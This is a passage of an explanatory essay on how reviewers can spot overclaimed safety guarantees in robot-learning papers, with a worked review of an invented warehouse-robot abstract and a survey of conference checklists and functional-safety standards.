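The theorem requires the new environment to fit the family in all relevant tiles at once, but the experiments report the median confidence over single tiles. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data give misleadingly low values. With a median, half of the tiles can have lower confidence than the reported value, perhaps including those next to a barrier. The method also updates each tile separately, so the joint confidence is the product of the tiles' values, and ten tiles at 0.78 give only 8%. The median is useful for detecting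 changed conditions, but it can't replace 1 − γ in the theorem.

Their second system uses real image processing. In the mountain car task, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and a vision network estimates its position from noisy images. Peper and colleagues guarantee a success probability of 99.91% within 200 steps for two starting states. In both, the car is already near the top and moving quickly towards it. Under the task's standard equations, it reaches the goal within four steps from either state, even at full throttle in the wrong direction, so these two results don't depend on the vision network. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble scaling to systems like this one.

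### Completing a modular proof

A researcher who proves safety using the true state can reply that engineers routinely verify complex systems in parts, with the proof for each part relying on stated assumptions about the others. Peper and colleagues call this a standard method. It is also practical, because a proof about the brakes and the controller stays valid when someone replaces the camera.

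The reply is fair if the paper states its assumption as a requirement that a perception system can meet. It is true that the cart is safe if the controller knows the exact distance, but no camera measures distance exactly. If the paper instead shows that the cart is safe while the distance error stays below 0.2 metres, the perception team has a limit to test against. The paper should then claim only that the controller is safe under this condition, and make no claim about the whole robot until someone has tested the camera.

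For the cart, that test should compare the camera's estimates with an independent measurement, such as a laser rangefinder, while the controller drives using the camera. The runs should cover the speeds, lighting and wall surfaces in the safety claim. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so the sample size is the number of runs, not images. By the rule of three, if the error never exceeds 0.2 metres in 300 independent runs, we can say with 95% confidence that it would exceed 0.2 metres in at most 1% of similar runs.

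The test also has to count delays and missed detections. At 1 metre per second, an image that is 0.1 seconds old overstates the distance by 10 centimetres, which is half the margin. A missed detection is worse, because if the network doesn't recognise the wall, there is no distance estimate to subtract a margin from. In one of the foggy or rainy scenes that Miao and colleagues show, the vision system failed to detect another vehicle. Engineers should repeat the runs whenever they change the controller, even if the camera stays the same, because a new controller may take the cart to places where nobody has measured the camera's error.

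## How a reviewer can find the gap

Reviewers usually have only a few hours for each paper, so they can't repeat months of training or check every line of a long proof. But they can often find an overclaim by comparing the abstract with the rest of the paper. For example, an abstract may describe a robot as safe when the theorem assumes stronger brakes than those listed in the hardware section.

### From the abstract to the evidence

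The reviewer starts by copying the strongest safety claim from the abstract, which usually contains a word like "guarantees", "provably" or "certified". Other researchers are most likely to repeat this sentence, and a careful limitations section later in the paper doesn't change its meaning.

The reviewer checks how the paper defines "safe", because definitions differ. Eisele and colleagues call a state safe if the robot hasn't failed yet, even when failure is unavoidable, and viable if the robot can still avoid failing. Other papers use "safe" for this second meaning, so two papers that both report staying in the safe set may have shown different things.

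The reviewer then lists the parts of a complete claim: the starting states, time horizon, model and disturbances, input bounds, policy as deployed, sensing and probability. For each part, the reviewer writes down what the copied sentence implies and what the theorem and experiments support, and adds one of four marks:

- **Proved:** a theorem or a sound verifier covers this part, and someone has checked the theorem's hypotheses.
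- **Tested:** the experiments cover it, for the conditions and number of runs reported.
- **Assumed:** the paper states it as a condition.
- **Absent:** the paper doesn't mention it.

A part can have two marks. A theorem may cover all future time in the model, for instance, while the trials last 30 seconds.

An important assumption becomes a problem when the abstract leaves it out. A fair abstract names the main assumptions and gives numbers for what the authors tested but did not prove. If either is missing, the reviewer can ask the authors about it.

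A reviewer can also compare the abstract's claim with what the method can normally deliver. The table by Schoellig and colleagues lists the guarantees of each family of methods and the prior knowledge each needs. Gaussian processes, for example, can support probabilistic constraint satisfaction, but they need a kernel and a noise model. When engineers tune a controller by Bayesian optimisation, its guarantees come from the structure of the controller. If an abstract promises more than the table's usual entry for its method, the paper needs something else, such as a filter or a verifier, to support the stronger guarantee.

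### Questions and quick checks

The table has one question for each kind of gap, roughly in the order in which a reader reaches the evidence.

| Possible gap | Question | Where to look | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Do the authors prove that a safe input always exists? | Assumptions before the main theorem; hardware specification | Substitute the real input bounds at a fast state on the edge of the safe set |
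| Training objective | Can the policy trade safety for reward? | Training objective; diagram of the deployed controller | Look for a filter that still runs after training; if there is only a cost limit, work out how many crashes it allows |
| States checked | Does the check cover the states between samples? | Verification section | Find the sample spacing ε and a proved Lipschitz constant L, and compare the margin with Lε |
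| Deployed policy | What did the verifier analyse? | Verification section; code | Trace which network it received: the barrier, the policy, or both together with the equations of motion |
| Model | How much model error does the guarantee allow? | Equations of motion; hardware section | Look for a limit with units, and calculate how far the robot moves during one update and any delay |
| Easy test | Would the robot be safe if it did nothing? | Equations used in the experiments | Set the input to zero and see whether the robot can still hit something |
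| Trials | How often could the robot fail and still produce this record? | Results table; number of seeds | Divide 3 by the number of independent clean episodes |
| Perception | What does the controller read? | List of observations; simulator code | See whether it reads the simulator's true state |
| Error bounds | Where does each constant come from? | Table of hyperparameters, often in an appendix | Look up β, B and L, and see whether the paper justifies the values |

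A reviewer can use the input-bound check to refute a claim with one line of arithmetic. A robot that can only brake needs v²/(2a) metres to stop from speed v, where a is its maximum deceleration. If the claimed safe set includes a state where the robot is moving towards an obstacle at speed v and is closer than that distance, the claim is false for this robot.

The zero-input check can't refute a safety claim, but it shows whether the test robot stays safe with no control input. If the robot does, a test record with no violations is only weak evidence that the filter works.

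For the trials, the reviewer should also check that the authors counted the event the theorem rules out. Bhave and Khound trained their barriers to keep vehicles out of a 40-centimetre margin around each obstacle. They report that some of their quadrotor's collision-free runs still entered this margin, by up to 25 centimetres. If a paper gives only the collision count, readers can't tell whether the robot stayed in the set the theorem is about.

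These checks can raise false alarms. Verifying only the barrier may be enough if a filter enforces that barrier on the robot. A value of β below the norm bound B is legitimate if the paper relies on a theorem that doesn't use B. Reviewers should therefore raise a failed check as a question first, unless it produces a counterexample.

### A worked review

The following abstract is invented, as is the paper behind it:

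> We present a provably safe reinforcement learning method for warehouse robots. A formally verified neural barrier function filters the actions of a camera-based policy and guarantees collision-free driving at all times. In simulation and on a real robot, our method has zero safety violations and completes deliveries 30% faster than existing methods.

The strongest claim is in the second sentence. In the body of the paper, the robot drives along a straight aisle at up to 2 m/s, and the obstacles are stationary boxes. A sound verifier took ten minutes to prove the barrier function valid for a robot that can brake at 3 m/s², but an appendix lists the real robot's maximum braking as 2 m/s². The filter updates 20 times a second. It gets the distance to the nearest box from the simulator or, on the real robot, from a motion-capture system with cameras mounted around the room. One trained policy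 completed 200 simulated runs and 20 real ones, each 30 seconds long, without a collision.

| Part of the claim | What the sentence implies | What the paper supports | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Any normal start | Every state with h ≥ 0 in the model; trials start at rest | Proved for the model |
| Time horizon | For ever | No time limit in the theorem; 30-second trials | Proved for the model; tested for 30 seconds |
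| Model and disturbances | A real warehouse | Exact equations, no delay, stationary boxes | Assumed |
| Input bounds | The robot's own brakes | 3 m/s² in the proof, 2 m/s² on the robot | Assumed, and wrong |
| Policy as deployed | The policy with its filter | Any policy behind a filter that acts continuously; trials at 20 updates a second | Proved for continuous time; tested at 20 updates a second |
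| Sensing | The robot's camera | Exact distance from the simulator or motion capture | Absent |
| Probability | No collisions, ever | 200 simulated and 20 real runs with one policy | Tested |

The input bounds are the most serious problem. Suppose a plot in the paper shows that the barrier function classifies the robot as safe at 2 m/s when it is 0.7 metres from a box. The robot could stop in 0.67 metres with the assumed brakes, but it needs 1 metre with its real ones, so it hits the box at about 1.1 m/s. The 20 clean runs don't contradict this, because the robot may never have come that close to a box at full speed.

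The other checks are quick. The robot moves up to 10 centimetres between updates, which the continuous-time theorem doesn't allow for. A moving robot keeps rolling when its input is zero, so it isn't passively safe and the trials do test the filter. If the runs were independent, they put an upper bound on this policy's collision rate of 1.5% per run in simulation and 13.9% on the real robot. The policy uses a camera but the filter uses motion capture, so the paper has no evidence that the robot would be safe without motion capture.

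A version of the abstract that claims as much as this evidence allows could read:

> We present a reinforcement learning method for robots that drive along warehouse aisles. A neural barrier function filters the actions of a camera-based policy. We prove that the filter prevents collisions from every state in a verified set, for a continuous-time model with stationary obstacles, exact distance measurements and braking of up to 3 m/s². Our robot brakes at only 2 m/s², so the proof does not cover it. The robot had no collisions in 20 runs with motion capture, which gives a 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the collision rate per run. The same policy had none in 200 simulated runs, which gives a bound of 1.5%. It completes deliveries 30% faster than existing methods.

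No author would want to publish the sentence about the brakes, and here there is a better option. The verifier runs in only ten minutes, so the authors can rerun it with the correct limit. If the barrier function fails the check, they can train a new one with a smaller safe set.

### Existing advice and rules

Kim advises that a paper on control barrier functions should state the safe set, the region where it claims safety, and whether the claim is for continuous time or for a controller that acts at intervals. If there are only heuristic reasons for a function, the paper should call it a candidate and not apply the invariance theorem to it. The paper should also show, by argument or computation, that an allowed input exists throughout the relevant region under the input bounds. This last step would have exposed the error in the invented paper.

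Demonstrations typically use between 10 and 100 trials, but Kim warns in the tutorial that even a system with a million successful runs can fail on the next one if nobody has proved invariance. Kim's advice doesn't cover cameras or guessed constants.

Conferences have more general rules. Under the 2026 reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewers consider whether a paper's claims are well supported and whether the authors are honest about its weaknesses. For theory papers, reviewers should weigh the assumptions against the novelty of the result and "standard norms of the existing literature". This is sensible for most theory, but it could lead reviewers to excuse a bad habit shared by a whole field. If most papers begin with "let h be a control barrier function", a reviewer may accept the assumption because it is familiar.

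NeurIPS authors also have to fill in a checklist, which Eisele and colleagues print with its guidelines at the end of their paper. The first question is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions and scope. According to the guidelines, claims should match the theoretical and experimental results and reflect how far those results are likely to generalise. Authors may mention ambitious goals if they make clear that the paper doesn't achieve them. Under another item, they should state or reference every assumption of a theorem in the theorem itself.

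These rules already forbid most of the overclaims in this field, but none of the 16 items specifically covers input bounds, update rates or what a verifier received. The "Safeguards" item concerns the misuse of released models.

Eisele and colleagues' claim fits the rules well. They justify their "yes" to the first question by describing large reductions in safety violations on two simulated tasks, which is what they measured. They also write in the main text that safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that their learned model is accurate.

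### Do checklists change papers?

No published study seems to have tested whether checklists reduce overclaimed safety guarantees. The closest evidence, on whether checklists lead authors to report more details of their methods, is mixed.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed the checklists of 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. It compared the submitters' answers with an earlier manual check of 50 papers from before the checklist existed. Reporting seemed to have increased on eight of ten items, but the new figures were self-reported and are probably too high. Reporting hardly changed over the period studied.

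Checklist answers are not always reliable. Magnusson and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS 2019, where authors claimed to provide code for 38.8% of submissions, but the share fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked. In their own data, papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted. Papers with "yes" for every item did worse than this trend predicts, perhaps because some authors ticked every box just to submit the form.

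Reviewers disagree about how much checklists help them. At two of the language-processing conferences, 77% of reviewers called the checklist answers somewhat or very useful. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 34% of reviewers at NeurIPS 2019 found the answers useful for evaluating a submission, although the question there was worded differently.

The best-designed study comes from animal research. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE. For about half, the journal asked authors to complete a checklist giving the page where they had reported each item. No manuscript in either group met all the requirements. Only one of 38 sub-items improved. The share of papers that adequately described how the animals were kept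 rose from 52.1% to 74.1%.

Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, which may explain the weak effect. Hair and colleagues cite better results at ten Nature journals, where a different checklist was mandatory, but the journals were not assigned at random. The trial gives reviewers a reason to compare checklist answers about safety claims with the manuscript themselves instead of relying on the authors' "yes".

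Sharing code has had similar problems. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four security conferences. Only 40% came with code or other materials, and only 44% of those materials ran successfully. Having committees evaluate the materials brought no statistically significant improvement.

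Keita and Homan propose that an independent service should sign a record of every run, including failed ones. This could expose authors who test ten checkpoints and report only the best, provided they do all their runs under the system. It wouldn't prevent overclaims, because a paper can still claim more than a genuine result supports.

Automated help may be better suited to finding overclaims than to finding invented results. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 in which a language model helped authors with their checklists. Keita and Homan object that such an assistant can't detect invented results. But many overclaims are visible in the text, such as when the braking limit in an appendix differs from the one in the proof.

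### What certification asks of a safety filter

A machine that works near people may have to meet industrial safety standards. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) compares safety filters with the standards for functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. These standards require developers to show that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Showing this by testing alone can be impractical, since published estimates for automated driving run to hundreds of millions of miles.

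Safety filters fit the standards in two ways. IEC 61508, the most general standard, recommends formal methods, particularly for systems with the strictest safety requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, requires supervisory logic that keeps an AI component within predefined limits.

Hess and colleagues express risk as a product of four factors:

risk = R × P₁ × P₂ × P₃.

R is how often the machine behaves hazardously, P₁ is the probability that this leads to a critical event, P₂ is the probability that the machine can't control the event, and P₃ is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. Suppose a warehouse robot's policy steers it toward an occupied area twice an hour, and someone is in its path 5% of the time. If the robot fails to stop in 2% of these cases and 10% of the resulting collisions cause a severe injury, the risk is 2 × 0.05 × 0.02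 × 0.1 = 0.0002 per hour, or one severe injury every 5,000 hours.

A safety filter mainly reduces P₂. Hess and colleagues write that a filter can reduce it to zero if the developers have a certified safe set and the disturbances, states and inputs are fully known and accurately measured. They call this an idealisation and write that in practice a filter can only lower the probability. To support P₂ = 2% by testing alone, a developer needs about 150 independent critical events without a failure.

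The standards also require developers to do work that no filter theorem covers, such as identifying hazards and defining the conditions in which the machine may operate. Standards for automated vehicles also require the system to detect when it is leaving those conditions and reach a state of minimal risk, for example by stopping. Reviewers of research papers can ask a simpler question about what the robot does if the filter's optimisation has no solution or a sensor stops working.

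Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing but don't say by how much. They warn that certifying a safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller. A paper that proves a filter safe in a model therefore contributes evidence for certification, but shouldn't describe the robot as certified.

### What to ask the authors for

The easiest change to request is a narrower claim, and often no other change is needed. Adding "in simulation", "for the nominal model" or "given exact state measurements" takes a minute and leaves the theorem and results unchanged. The reviewer should suggest the exact wording, because a vague comment about overclaiming is hard to act on.

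If the authors want to keep the stronger claim, a reviewer can ask them to release the networks and the verifier's logs so that other researchers can run a second verifier. The release should include the exact checkpoint used in the trials, the input bounds and tolerances given to the verifier, and any regions where verification was inconclusive. Reviewers may have to ask explicitly, since only 46% of the submissions that Magnusson and colleagues studied claimed to link to code.

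A reviewer can reasonably ask for a falsification run when a paper claims safety over a wide range of conditions but tests only random episodes. The run should search over the full range of starting states and disturbances that the claim covers, and the paper should report the computing budget and the smallest safety margin found. A search that finds no collision still doesn't justify the word "guarantee".

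A new proof can take months, so it is fair to require one for acceptance only if the guarantee is the paper's main contribution. Authors should usually be free to narrow the claim instead. If a barrier function fails under the real input bounds, they can change only h, the gain in α and the region where they claim safety, according to Kim's analysis.

Reviewers also shouldn't ask for evidence that the claim doesn't need. A theory paper that claims safety only for a model doesn't need robot experiments, and under the NeurIPS guidelines, reviewers shouldn't penalise theory papers for a lack of experiments.

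### Would strict reviewing punish candid authors?

Authors have reason to worry that candour will hurt their paper's chances. If two papers have the same theorem and the same 100 trials without a failure, a hurried reviewer may prefer the one that claims "guaranteed collision-free navigation" to the one that lists its assumptions and reports that the failure rate could be 3%.

The NeurIPS checklist says that authors might fear being penalised for honesty about limitations, and that reviewers will be instructed not to do this. The preamble, as printed in *FormCoach* (2025), adds that a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. But the checklist also says that a "no" to the question about claims "will not be perceived well", so an author who suspects that the abstract goes too far still has an incentive to answer "yes".

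Bhave and Khound report that a simple hand-designed barrier with the same backup check was as safe as their learned one in the quadrotor tests, and that the learned barrier's advantage lies in which starting states it accepts. A reviewer could use this admission against them, but a rival paper that omitted the comparison would have given readers less evidence.

A reviewer can also be too pedantic. An abstract has no room for every assumption, and "provably safe" has a technical meaning in control theory, where specialists expect the proof to be about a model. If the abstract or introduction names the model and its main assumptions, a reviewer has little reason to object to the phrase.

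But people outside the specialty also read these papers. An engineer who believes that a filter guarantees safety may set P₂ to zero, which makes the calculated risk zero no matter how often the policy acts unsafely or how badly a collision would hurt someone. The engineer might then remove a bumper sensor or let people walk closer to the robot. For the hypothetical warehouse robot, this mistake could lead to a collision at walking speed, and preventing it would have taken one sentence in the paper or ten minutes of computing.

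Reviewers can protect candid authors by filling in the same list of parts for every paper and comparing the marks. In the example of the two papers with identical evidence, both would get the same marks, and only the one that promises collision-free navigation would have to change its abstract.
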